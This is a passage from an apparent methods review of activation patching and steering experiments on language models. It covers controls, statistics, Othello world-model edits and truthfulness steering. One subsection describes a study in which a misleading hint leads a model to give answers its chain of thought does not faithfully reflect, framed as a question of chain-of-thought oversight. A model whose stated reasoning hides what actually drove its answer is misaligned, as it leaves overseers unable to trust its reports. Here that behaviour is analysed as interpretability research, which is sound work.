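Jiang and colleagues conclude that the state from which the model answers already reflects the conflict. The large repair shows where the outcome of the conflict ends up, but not how the model should have resolved it. To trace how the document influenced that state, they replaced parts of the attention calculation separately. Replacing the content that attention carries forward produced 68% of the repair available from attention, and replacing the weight it puts on each token produced 12%.

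Taking the donor state from before the answer begins avoids part of the problem, because the donor cannot yet contain a finished text. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) studied Qwen3 models that can either reason in writing first or answer directly. The tests used instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or writing a set number of words. When one mode succeeded and the other failed, Senthil Kumar copied the output of a single attention or feedforward block, at all the prompt tokens, from the successful run into the failing one.

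Among 156 failures on rules about exact form, such as avoiding commas, where reasoning had hurt, 52% were repaired by at least one of these patches. Among 59 failures on rules that need planning, such as word counts, where reasoning had helped, the figure was 31%. The second figure may be lower because some of the benefit comes from the written reasoning, which a patch to the prompt can't supply. But where any patch worked, more than three quarters of the patches tried on that failure worked. The useful information may be spread through the network, or these failures may have been so close to correct that almost any change would fix them.

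A correct answer in any of these experiments doesn't establish that the patch restored the computation. The donor run succeeds at the same task as the failing run, so its answer is right for both, and the patch may have only copied that answer. In the equality task described earlier, the donor's answer would have been wrong after the patch, so copying it could not have passed the test. Restoration experiments give up that check to get a donor that closely matches the failing run. The loss matters in practice, because Quirke could repair a damaged run by putting back an attention head's own state, but moving such a state to a different prompt didn't transfer the operation.

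### Two samples from the same prompt

The closest possible match is a donor run on exactly the same prompt. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) obtained pairs of correct and incorrect runs from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, by sampling its words with some randomness. Given "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", the model sometimes wrote the correct answer, "Naypyidaw", and sometimes "Yangon". Of 61 prompts, 27 produced at least two right and at least two wrong answers in 20 attempts.

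Two runs on the same prompt have identical hidden states until they write different words. Akarlar therefore waited until just after the first word-piece, replaced the wrong run's hidden state at one layer with the state from another run, the donor, and let the model continue. The table compares donors, using eight prompts for the main condition.

| Donor state | Wrong runs corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|
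| Right run, same prompt | 8 of 24 | 33.3% |
| Right run, another prompt | 6 of 48 | 12.5% |
| Another wrong run, same prompt | 3 of 24 | 12.5% |
| No patch, prompt sampled again | 5 of 48 | 10.4% |

Copying a state from a correct run on a different prompt tests whether a state from any correct run would help, and copying one from another incorrect run on the same prompt tests whether the disturbance alone would help. Neither improved on resampling by more than a couple of points. If these figures hold up, the state has to come from a correct run on the same prompt to help more than that.

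The samples are too small to rely on. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the patch had no effect, is 0.025 for the comparison with no patch and 0.056 for the one with another prompt. For 8 versus 3 successes out of 24, the same test gives about 0.17. The 24 trials also came from only eight prompts, so they aren't all independent.

Across all 28 layers, Akarlar's correction rate averaged 16.0%, not far above the controls. Results for the same patch also varied between the paper's experiments. Patching layer 20 just after the first word-piece gave correction rates of 33.3%, 29.2%, 20.8% and 12.5%, or eight, seven, five and three successes out of 24. The lowest rate is no better than the controls. Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per condition, with the layer chosen in advance.

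Even if the 33.3% figure were reliable, it would not show whether the patch restores the correct computation or just supplies part of the answer. By the time of the patch, the donor run has already begun to write "Naypyidaw", so its state may carry little more than the start of the right word. Akarlar acknowledges that the method measures the consequences of the split between the runs, not its cause. Patching four successive steps corrected 33.3% of runs, compared with 12.5% for one step in the same experiment, but four donor states can also hold more of the answer than one.

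Failures are also ambiguous, because layers below the patch still hold the wrong word and later steps can read it there. Something similar may explain why Shih and colleagues found almost no effect from a single natural state at layers where steering worked.

Breaking right runs was much easier than correcting wrong ones. Copying a state from a wrong run into a right one made the answer wrong in 87.5% of trials at the best layer and 68.5% on average. Akarlar compares a wrong answer to a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave. A simpler possible explanation is that the patch merely disrupted the run and made the model generate a new answer. The model was right only 10.4% of the time when it started these prompts afresh, so such a patch would break many more right answers than it fixed. The controls in the table all test correction. To support the basin account, Akarlar would also need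 to show that right runs survive an equally disruptive patch, such as a state from another right run.

### Copying states out of written reasoning

Models usually do much better on arithmetic problems when they write out their reasoning (a chain of thought). Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used this gap to look for useful hidden states within the reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B solved 84.6% of 1,319 school math problems when it wrote out its reasoning and 8.7% when prompted to give only the number.

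They copied the hidden state at one token of the written reasoning into the direct-answer run on the same problem, at the same layer. The copied state replaced the one at the last prompt token, just before the model began its answer. They repeated this for each token of the reasoning at about half the layers.

At least one patch led to the right answer on 99.5% of the problems. The six exceptions were all among the 211 problems where the written reasoning had gone wrong. The 99.5% figure is less impressive than it sounds because each problem had so many chances. A typical solution of about 170 tokens, with 16 layers, allows roughly 2,700 patches. If each patch had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the right answer by luck, independently of the others, at least one would succeed on 93% of problems. The success rate of individual patches is more informative, and it ranged from 18% to 33%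 depending on the layer.

Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether the donor state's content mattered by taking about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replacing each donor state with a random vector of the same length. The model still got the right answer in 20.7% of cases, so those successes needed nothing from the donor state except its length.

They attribute the other four fifths to the donor's content, but the control can't fully support that because it left out the patches that had failed. If random vectors succeeded 20% of the time everywhere, including where the real states failed, the control would give the same result, even though the real states would be only slightly better than noise overall. Running the random vectors on all the patches would settle this. The content evidently matters somewhat, since donor states from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time and those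 from numbers used in a calculation only 13.2%.

What the model wrote after a patch helps explain both results:

| Output after the patch | Share right |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning in words | 62.5% |
| Equations only | 51.8% |
| Abbreviated reasoning | 36.6% |
| Answer only | 10.8% |

The patched model did well when the patch led it to show its work, against the prompt's instruction, but when it gave only a number it did little better than with no patch. When it showed its work, it probably worked out the answer after the patch rather than getting it from the donor state. Even then, it may not have repeated the donor run's computation. The patch may only have cancelled the instruction not to show steps, leaving the model to solve the problem as it normally would. A random vector could sometimes cancel the instruction too, which would explain how noise can lead to the right number.

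The results for different donor token positions support the same conclusion. When the model had room to write, the best single combination of position and layer in the first quarter of the reasoning recovered up to 80% of problems, compared with at most 24% for any later quarter. When the model could write fewer than 25 tokens, states from the last quarter recovered the most, though only after a search over at least 50 combinations. Early states seem to start the model reasoning, while late ones are more likely to carry the answer. Limiting how much a model can write after a patch therefore helps separate these effects.

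### Directions that depend on knowing the answer

In a follow-up from November 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas used patching results to compute a direction for each question. They sorted the states in the model's written reasoning into those that led to the right answer when patched and those that didn't, averaged each group, and subtracted half the second average from the first. They then rotated the last hidden state of the direct-answer prompt to point along this direction, keeping its length, and let the model answer. The table shows mean accuracy over 25 tasks.

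| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Direction for each question | 85% | 86% |
| Direction averaged over a task | 46% | 50% |

The model was more accurate with a separate direction for each question than with written reasoning, and it generated about a tenth as much text. But sorting the states requires the correct answer, so nobody can build such a direction for a question whose answer is unknown. Mehrafarin and Konstas also tried to predict the direction from the prompt alone, but accuracy stayed about the same as when the model answered directly.

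Sorting hidden states by whether they lead to the correct answer can also put that answer into the steering direction. If the correct answer is "true", the successful group includes every state that makes the model write "true", whether or not the model reasoned correctly. On a set of true/false logic expressions, Llama steered toward the successful group reached 100% accuracy with about three tokens of output, compared with 84% when it wrote out its reasoning. Steering toward the average of the unsuccessful group gave 7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, though unreadable answers also counted as wrong. The edit seems to supply the answer more than it restores the reasoning.

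On the school math problems, by contrast, Llama wrote an average of 39 tokens, often short calculations, and accuracy rose from 9% to 86%. The direction averaged over a task, which could hardly contain the answer to any one question, raised accuracy to 32%. On another set of multi-step arithmetic problems, it raised accuracy from near zero to 48%. These were the only two tasks on which the averaged direction raised accuracy by more than ten points. Most likely, part of the effect is a general push to write out steps, which helps on arithmetic, and much of the rest is specific to each question and may include its answer.

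### Answers a hint changed, and answers it didn't

A patch that repairs failing runs may have much the same effect on runs in which nothing went wrong. To test for this, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave DeepSeek-14B multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading hint that a Stanford professor believed a particular wrong option. In 48 cases, the model answered correctly without the hint but chose the professor's option with it.

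If one place in the network carries the hint's influence, replacing the state there with the state from the run without the hint should remove that influence. Li and colleagues searched six layers and the last 24 input tokens for such a place. They compared 33 cases in which the hint changed the model's answer with 33 matched cases in which the model saw a hint but kept the right answer. For each patch, they calculated restoration, setting values below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1.

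The search selected, from 144 places, those where restoration was higher for answers the hint had changed than for answers it had not, so the higher restoration there was not independent evidence of a difference. Restoration was lower for the changed answers both when Li and colleagues patched the most promising places together and when they tested the selected places on other cases. None of their seven tests established that restoration was higher for the changed answers.

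This comparison determines whether the patch is selective. As with steering, testing only the changed answers can't distinguish a patch that undoes the hint from one that raises the right answer's margin on every question.

The null result doesn't show that the patches were unselective, however. Restoration divides by the margin that the hint took away, which is often small when the answer didn't change. A made-up pair of cases shows the effect:

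| Case | Margin without hint | With hint | After patch | Margin regained | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answer | +3 | −1 | +1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Unchanged answer | +3 | +2.5 | +3 | 0.5 | 1 |

The patch moves the margin four times as far in the changed case but gets half the score. If a hint raises the right answer's margin, the denominator is negative and the score is even harder to interpret. Capping scores at 1 also hides whether a patch restores the margin exactly or overshoots. Li and colleagues point out these problems and add that they measured the margin at the next token, so the scores don't show how many final answers a patch would have changed.

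The hint may still work through an identifiable mechanism. Its influence could be spread over many layers or lie outside the places searched. Repeating the comparison with the raw change in margin, and with counts of fixed and broken answers in each group, would remove the problem with the denominator.

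## Which controls rule out which explanations?

Running a model with and without an edit shows whether the edit changed the answer. A general disturbance, a push toward "yes" or a real correction could each cause that change. To tell them apart, a researcher needs controls, which are further runs that change one thing about the edit, chosen so that each explanation predicts a different result.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result if the rival is right | Result if it is wrong |
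|---|---|---|---|
| The answer was nearly a tie | Repeat the run at strength zero | Some answers flip anyway | No answers flip |
| Any disturbance of this size flips answers | Random vectors of equal size | They flip as many answers as v | They flip far fewer |
| Any push along directions where hidden states vary flips answers | Structured vectors of equal size, such as another task's vector | They do as well as v | v does better |
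| v disrupts the model whichever way it points | Subtract v | The effect is the same | The effect reverses |
| v adds directly to the output scores | Add v at the wrong layer, including after the last one | It works there too | It works only at certain earlier layers |
| Only an unnaturally large push works | Shrink v to the size of a natural difference | Nothing happens | A smaller effect remains |
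| v favours a word or letter | Swap the answer labels | The effect stays with the old label | The effect follows the meaning |
| A change to the output would do as well | Add a constant to the logit of the answer token | It fixes as many answers and breaks no more | The edit fixes more for the same number broken |
| Any donor state would do (for patching) | Donors from other prompts | They work as well | Only the matching donor works |
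| The edit pushes every answer one way | Give already-correct cases the same edit | Right answers break | Right answers survive |

A vector that passes the control in one row may still fail the others. For example, a vector that acts directly on the word "yes" will have a larger effect than random vectors, and its effect will reverse when it is subtracted. Only the controls in the later rows will show that it acts on the word itself.

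### Why random vectors are weak opponents

The usual random vector is isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely. A researcher makes one by drawing each entry from the same normal distribution and rescaling the result to the length of v. In d dimensions, its cosine with v is typically about 1/√d, or 0.014 for 5,000 dimensions, so the two vectors are almost at right angles.

Hidden states vary mostly along a few directions. If, for example, 50 of the 5,000 dimensions carry 90% of the variation, a random vector will have only about 1% of its squared length in those 50 dimensions, while v, a difference between two averages of real states, may have most of its squared length there. If later layers respond mainly to those dimensions, v will have a larger effect than every random vector, whatever v represents.

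Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested what can be concluded when a steering vector outperforms random ones. They steered Qwen3-14B with a vector meant to stop it from agreeing with users' mistakes, and compared the vector's effect with that of 960 others. On average, vectors at about right angles to the original had 29% of its effect, those with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 had 73%, and those with a similarity of about 0.9 had 97%. Many vectors that only loosely resemble the original would therefore also have outperformed random ones. The figures come from one behaviour at one layer, and the averages mix vectors of different kinds.

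A covariance-matched vector is a stricter control because it favours the directions in which real states vary. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) estimated the mean and covariance of 32,000 hidden states and drew random states from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance. The difference between two such states gives a direction for the control vector. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) warns against subtracting the state that the researcher is about to edit, because the resulting vector partly erases that state and changes the output more. Both random states should therefore be independent of the state being edited.

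Control directions can also be built from real states. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) builds them in the same way as contrastive directions, but from randomly paired states, so that they match in everything except meaning. Unlike these directions, a vector for another task has a coherent meaning of its own and is known to work in at least one setting. If it flips the penguin answer as often as v does, the flip doesn't depend on what v represents. This control showed that the effect of the Qwen function vector tested by Shih and colleagues didn't depend on what that vector represented. In the same test, an average of natural changes from other prompts, enlarged to the same size, also did slightly better than the intended vector.

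Some structured controls resemble v too closely. To remove the meaning from v, Luo and colleagues took the pairs of hidden states whose differences average to v, reversed each difference with probability one half, and averaged again. But each difference contains some of v, and the random signs rarely cancel that part exactly. The new average is short, and rescaling it enlarges what is left of v along with everything else. A quarter of the 320 vectors made this way had a cosine above 0.5 with v. Four had a larger effect than v, enough for v to fail the strict test that Luo and colleagues had set, but all four had cosines above 0.8 with v. Because a larger effect from such a similar vector is poor evidence against v, they recommend reporting the cosines along with the result.

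### Equal size, equal disturbance

Random vectors can also change a model's output, so researchers should compare the effect of v with theirs rather than with zero. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), steering with the real vectors raised a text-scoring model's average score from 3.44 to 4.61, while all ten sets of random vectors lowered it to between 1.80 and 2.21. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, random vectors on average moved the answer in the intended direction.

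Two vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues instead adjusted the strength of every vector until each changed the output probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They chose these strengths without looking at the behaviour under test. If one vector then moves the answer further than another, it does so because its direction is more specific to that behaviour, not because it disturbs the model more overall.

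*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used both kinds of matching, along with vectors built from shuffled labels, in 109 settings. The real vectors produced an average gain of 0.124 in the intended direction, while all three controls averaged near zero. In over a quarter of the settings, however, the real vector's gain did not exceed the 97.5th percentile of gains from random vectors of equal length.

### Sign, layer and labels

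Subtracting v is an easy control to run, and it works well on margins. Luo and colleagues found that adding the vector changed the margin by +4.23 and subtracting it changed the margin by −3.90. A general disturbance would not produce these opposite effects. Net gain can mislead when the edit is gated. Li and Li found that the reversed vector had a net gain of 14 in Phi-3.5-mini, the same as a random vector, because most of the decisions their router selected were already wrong.

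The wrong-layer control added the Qwen3-8B vector at layer 26 instead of layer 21, without changing its length. Across 87 errors, the number corrected minus the number changed to another wrong action fell from 24 to 5. This shows that the layer matters, but hidden states often grow with depth, so the same vector may also be a relatively weaker push at the later layer. Rescaling the vector would change both its layer and its length. To test whether a vector pushes directly on the output, a researcher can add it after the last layer, where only the final scoring remains. When Shih and colleagues did this, their function vectors had −3% and 6% of the reference effect, compared with 54% and 82% at the usual layers. They give this result little weight because the error in a numerical check in the same experiment was about ten times the limit they had set.

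Swapping labels separates meaning from wording. Let g₁ be the change in the margin for A over B when A means yes, and g₂ the change when B means yes. Then

effect that follows the meaning = (g₁ − g₂)/2

effect that stays with the letter = (g₁ + g₂)/2

If an edit moves the margin by +3 under the first code and +1 under the second, its effect on meaning is 1 and its effect on the letter A is 2. A researcher who used only the first code would have attributed all 3 to meaning.

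*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows that vectors meant to steer toward a meaning can instead steer toward an answer letter. The researchers built vectors from questions about whether behaviour is taboo, normal or expected, with the answers coded A, B and C in that order. Steering moved the margin by 4.63 in the intended direction. They then reassigned the letters in five other ways without changing the vectors. The push toward the old letters stayed between 3.00 and 4.13, while the push toward the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. The component along directions that change the answer letters' scores had only 15.4% of the vectors' squared length but kept 96.3% of the push toward the old letters.

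On another dataset, of moral judgments about actions, the vectors followed the meaning, so the result of one swapped-label test doesn't generalize to all tasks. The test also requires a model that can use the swapped labels. Gao and colleagues checked this by measuring the models' accuracy without steering, because if a model can't use the labels, its vector could wrongly appear to ignore meaning.

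### Cases that were already right

The best test of selectivity pairs a prompt in which the user asserts a wrong answer with an otherwise identical prompt in which the user asserts the right one. Luo and colleagues wrote such a pair for each of 64 facts. A vector that makes the model more truthful should help with the first prompt and do no harm with the second. Across two models and two ways of scoring answers, steering always raised the score when the user was wrong. In three of the four combinations, it also lowered the score when the user was right, as we would expect if the vector simply made the model disagree with the user.

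The results also depend on how the answers are measured. When three people rated the models' free-text answers to the same prompts, steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite correct mistaken users more often, with no detectable harm when the user was right. Qwen3-14B, which had the only good result on the scores, showed no reliable improvement in these ratings.

For patching, the equivalent precaution is to run each control on every case. Mehrafarin and colleagues tried random donor states only in cases where real donor states had succeeded, so we don't know how often random states would succeed across all cases.

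### How many random vectors?

If v were just another random vector, it would be equally likely to come first, last or anywhere between when ranked with n random ones. Its chance of coming first would be 1/(n + 1). The p-value is therefore

p = (1 + number of random vectors that do at least as well as v) / (n + 1)

With 5 random vectors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or 0.17, so even a perfect result can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The minimum falls to 0.05 with 19 vectors and to 0.017 with the 59 that Li and Li used. *How Far Can You Steer?* used only 20 for each control, so it treats its comparisons as descriptive.

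Using several families of control vectors requires more vectors in each family. Luo and colleagues compared v with three families at a threshold of 0.01 and applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With 100 vectors in each family, the smallest possible corrected value was 3/101, about 0.03, so v could not have passed. They increased the number to 320, which lowered the smallest possible value to 0.009.

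A p-value of 0.017 from 59 random vectors means only that none of them did as well as v. It doesn't show whether v did slightly better or ten times better, so the best random result should be reported with it. The p-value also accounts only for chance in the choice of vector, because the questions stay fixed. A different test is needed to show whether the result would hold on new questions.

### A paired test for fixed and broken answers

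The edited and unedited models answer the same questions, so the natural test compares how many answers the edit fixed with how many it broke. If an edit neither helps nor harms, it is as likely to fix an answer as to break one. McNemar's test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would then be. Liu's erasure of the overthinking direction fixed 131 answers and broke 177 (p = 0.010). The learned edit fixed 140 and broke 104 (p = 0.025). Treating the learned edit's result as two separate samples of 1,273 questions would give a p-value of about 0.13, because the many questions that didn't change would add noise.

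The same test can compare two edits. In Qwen3-8B, Li and Li's hidden-state edit moved 14 errors to other wrong actions, and their shift in output scores moved 21. Comparing these counts with the test gives p = 0.189.

### How many questions?

Suppose a researcher wants to show that more than half of the errors an edit moves reach the right answer. With n such errors, the standard error of the hit rate is about 0.5/√n. To have an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at 0.05, the true rate must lie about 2.5 standard errors above 0.50. Solving for n gives

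n ≈ (1.25 / distance from 0.50)²

A hit rate of 0.73 is 0.23 above 0.50, which gives an n of about 30. A hit rate of 0.58 is 0.08 above 0.50, which gives an n of about 244. Exact calculations by Li and Li give 30 and 245 for these rates, and 620 for a rate of 0.55. Their Qwen3-4B hit rate of 0.58, from 64 errors, is only 1.25 standard errors above 0.50.

Showing that an edit rarely breaks right answers also takes many cases. Li and Li set the minimum at 59 with no breaks, because an edit that breaks 5% of right answers would still leave 59 in a row intact with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The minimum rises to 93 with one break and 124 with two.

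### Choosing the layer and strength

A researcher who tries many settings and reports the best one will find an apparent effect even when there is no real one. Suppose an edit flips 60 answers at each of 50 combinations of layer and strength, and each flip is equally likely to correct an answer or spoil it. The net gain at each setting has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √60, or about 7.7 answers. If the settings were independent, the best of the 50 would have a net gain of about 17 answers on average. On new questions, that setting's average net gain would be zero.

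The remedy is to choose the layer, strength and any gate on one set of questions and count hits on another. Li and Li fixed these and the random vectors before they opened their test data. In Qwen3-4B, the hit rate ranged from 0.525 to 0.911 depending on the strength, so choosing the strength on the test data could have changed the conclusion. The controls need the same tuning as v. If a researcher tunes the strength of v but leaves the random vectors at a default strength, v has an advantage unrelated to its direction.

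Liu tried 29 fixed edits before the learned edit, which weakens the evidence from the learned edit's p-value. If 30 useless edits were tested independently, at least one would reach p ≤ 0.025 about half the time. Correcting for all 30 attempts seems too harsh, because the learned edit was a different kind of method with a reason to work better. Still, repeating the test on new questions would be more informative than the original p-value.

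### Showing that an edit has no effect

An experiment may fail to find an effect only because it was too small. To support a claim of no effect, a researcher can run an equivalence test. The researcher chooses in advance the smallest change that would matter, then tests whether the data exclude changes at least that large in either direction. At the 0.05 level, the test passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between a decrease and an increase of that size.

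To pass Liu's equivalence test, an edit's interval for the change in accuracy had to fall within ±2.5 points. The edit with a separate vector for each kind of error changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.4 to +2.0, so it passed (p = 0.039). It would have failed with limits of ±2. Even if the true effect was exactly zero, the test had only about a 20% chance of passing, because the interval was nearly as wide as the limits. Liu argues that 29 results near zero are jointly decisive. They strengthen the case, but they are not 29 independent pieces of evidence, because most of them share the same questions.

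A null result also needs a positive control to show that the procedure could have found an effect. Liu successfully steered refusals with the same code. Luo and colleagues recommend planting vectors with a known resemblance to an effective one to find out how close the resemblance must be for the test to detect it.

### The penguin vector with invented counts

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has 600 yes/no questions about animals, uses 200 to choose the layer and strength for v, and keeps 400 for the test. The right answer is yes for half of the 400. Without an edit, the model's output is wrongly "no" on 80 test questions and wrongly "yes" on 40. The columns show three possible results of the experiment.

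| | General disturbance | Push on a used representation | Selective correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "no" fixed, of 80 | 24 | 56 | 48 |
| Wrong "yes" fixed, of 40 | 12 | 0 | 22 |
| Right "no" broken, of 160 | 48 | 60 | 4 |
| Right "yes" broken, of 120 | 36 | 0 | 3 |
| Net gain | −48 | −4 | +63 |
| Paired test | p < 0.001 | p = 0.78 | p < 0.001 |
| Average flips from 59 random vectors | 118 | 9 | 9 |
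| Random vectors with at least as many flips as v | 27 (p = 0.47) | 0 (p = 0.017) | 0 (p = 0.017) |
| Flips from another task's vector | 121 | 14 | 12 |
| Flips from v at natural size | 2 | 31 | 20 |
| Flips when v is subtracted | 119, both ways | 64, all to "no" | 63, of which 58 break right answers |
| Labels swapped | Neither letter gains | The letter for yes gains | The letter for the right answer gains |
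| Answers fixed by a constant on "yes" that breaks as many | 65 | 55 | 15 |

If the researcher had tested only the 80 questions to which the model wrongly answered "no", the push would have looked like the best correction of the three.

In the first column, v flips 30% of the answers in every group, and so do random vectors. The paired test is highly significant, but it shows only that disturbing the hidden state makes the answers worse.

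The net gain in the second column is close to zero, but v flipped 116 answers, all from no to yes. The flips at natural size and the result with swapped labels suggest that v changes a feature meaning "the true answer is yes", which later layers use. However, v is useless for correcting the model, and adding a constant to the output fixes almost as many answers with the same damage.

The third column is the only one where wrong answers of both kinds become right and nearly all the right answers stay right. The edit breaks 7 of 280 right answers, and the upper 95% limit on that rate is just under 5%. A constant that broke 7 right answers would fix only 15 wrong ones, so a shift of criterion can't account for the result.

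### What no control in the table can settle

Even the third column would not establish that the model uses v in unedited runs. A patch through a dormant route can work at natural size and track the donor's value correctly, as it did in the three-number network of Makelov and colleagues. Evidence that the model ordinarily uses v has to come from unedited runs. For instance, the researcher could take pairs of similar questions and check whether natural differences along v correlate with differences in the margin. A correlation could still be due to something that accompanies v, so this evidence supplements the edits but can't replace them.

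The controls also can't show that a selective edit restored the computation that went wrong, because an edit that supplied each right answer from elsewhere would produce much the same counts.

These controls also cannot establish what v means. If the true answer and the popular answer agree on every test question, a vector for "most people would say yes" will pass every control that a vector for "the true answer is yes" would pass. Asking whether penguins have knees helps separate the two meanings because many people would get the answer wrong, but each new question like this rules out only the alternative meanings that someone has thought of.

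## How well supported are well-known claims based on hidden-state edits?

The best evidence that a model uses an edited representation comes from a small transformer trained on a board game, because the rules of the game determine how the output should change after each edit. In full-size language models, researchers have edited directions associated with truth, sentiment, and other people's beliefs. These edits also change the output, but it is harder to tell what they change inside the model. For example, editing the refusal direction controls whether a chat model refuses requests, but this doesn't show that the model has a single variable for refusal.

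### The board in an Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model was given only lists of squares, never a board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. A nonlinear probe could recover the contents of the squares from its hidden states with as little as 1.7% error, compared with at least 25% for an untrained network.

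To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the hidden state until the probe decoded a different board from it, for instance one with a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. They did not change the list of moves. If the model works out legal moves from the board, it should predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. For a board with N legal moves, they took the model's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

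*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then reported a simpler edit. Linear probes for black, white and empty squares had reached only about 75% accuracy. But the model represents discs relative to the player whose turn it is, and linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate. Adding the probe's vector for one square to the hidden state was enough to change that square in the model's representation of the board.

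| Edit | Errors per case without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, boards that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The baseline in this table is the unedited model, not a model edited with random vectors, but neither a general disturbance nor a direct effect on the output can easily explain the results. The vector for changing a particular square is the same in every game, while the moves that the change makes legal depend on the surrounding discs. A vector that only raised the scores of certain moves would therefore be right in some positions and wrong in others. Like the test that changes the next move in the quaternion task, this test requires later computation to combine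 the edited value with other information.

Both teams repeated the edit at several layers. An edit at one layer leaves information about the original board at earlier tokens, which later layers can use to undo the change. In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that editing a single layer still had some effect, and compares the hidden state to scratch paper that several layers write on and read from. The repeated edits show what the model does when researchers maintain a changed board across layers, but they don't identify a single layer where the model stores the board.

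The model can also find legal moves without first computing the board. If it always relied on the board, the correct board should always appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes appear first, and more often as the board fills up. Yet board edits still worked on 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors per case. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several circuits, perhaps including a simpler one for late positions, where most empty squares are legal moves. A successful edit shows that the model can compute moves from the board, but it may rely on something else in a particular unedited run.

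The result also doesn't extend to every model that plays Othello. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) compared the model trained on random games with one trained on championship games. When the researchers replaced some moves with other legal ones, the random-game model continued to play almost perfectly, but the championship model failed immediately. When two openings led to the same board, the championship model also usually treated them as different situations. Yet a probe could recover the board from that model too, with about 9% error at the best layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found board information in seven other language models trained on the game, but such findings show only that this information can be decoded.

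Even the model trained on random games follows the rules imperfectly. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The paper found that linear probes can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, but left open whether an edit could make the model break a chosen rule. The edits so far support a strong but narrow conclusion: a transformer trained on random games uses a representation of the board to predict legal moves, at least some of the time.

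### A push toward truthful answers

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction that would make models answer such questions more truthfully. They trained a probe on the output of each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was 83.3% accurate. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each one's output in the direction from its average on false answers to its average on true ones. The shift is the same for every question, so this amounts to steering with one fixed vector per layer.

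The table gives scores in percent. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative, so the first column combines truthfulness and informativeness.

| Model and edit | True and informative | True | Right in multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
| LLaMA-7B, random direction | 31.2 | 32.3 | 25.8 |
| LLaMA-7B, truth direction | 42.3 | 45.1 | 28.8 |
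| Alpaca | 32.5 | 32.7 | 27.8 |
| Alpaca, truth direction | 65.1 | 66.6 | 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 55.6 | 33.3 |
| Vicuna, truth direction | 74.0 | 88.6 | 38.9 |

The gains in written answers are large, and the random direction barely helped. Li and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each direction, which is fairer than leaving the control untuned. But at the chosen strengths, the truth direction changed the model's predictions on ordinary text more than ten times as much as the random one (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.27, compared with 0.02). A random vector that changed these predictions as much as the truth direction would have been a stricter control.

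Some of the gain came from giving less informative answers. Dividing the first column by the second gives the share of answers that were informative, which fell from about 93% to 84% in Vicuna. Li and colleagues also found that LLaMA answered "I have no comment" more often as they increased the strength of the edit. In multiple choice, where that reply isn't available, the gains were only three to six points. In another version of the experiment, which used 5% of the questions to find the direction, LLaMA's multiple-choice score barely rose (25.7% to 25.9%), while its share of true written answers rose from 31.6% to 49.1%. The edit evidently changed what the model wrote more than how it ranked true answers against false ones.

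TruthfulQA also can't distinguish a vector for truth from one for doubting popular beliefs, because many people get its questions wrong. The same vector at the same strength also raised LLaMA's accuracy on ordinary questions, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. A vector that only made the model doubt popular beliefs would probably not have helped on all three. However, without counts of fixed and broken answers, these net gains don't show how selective the edit was.

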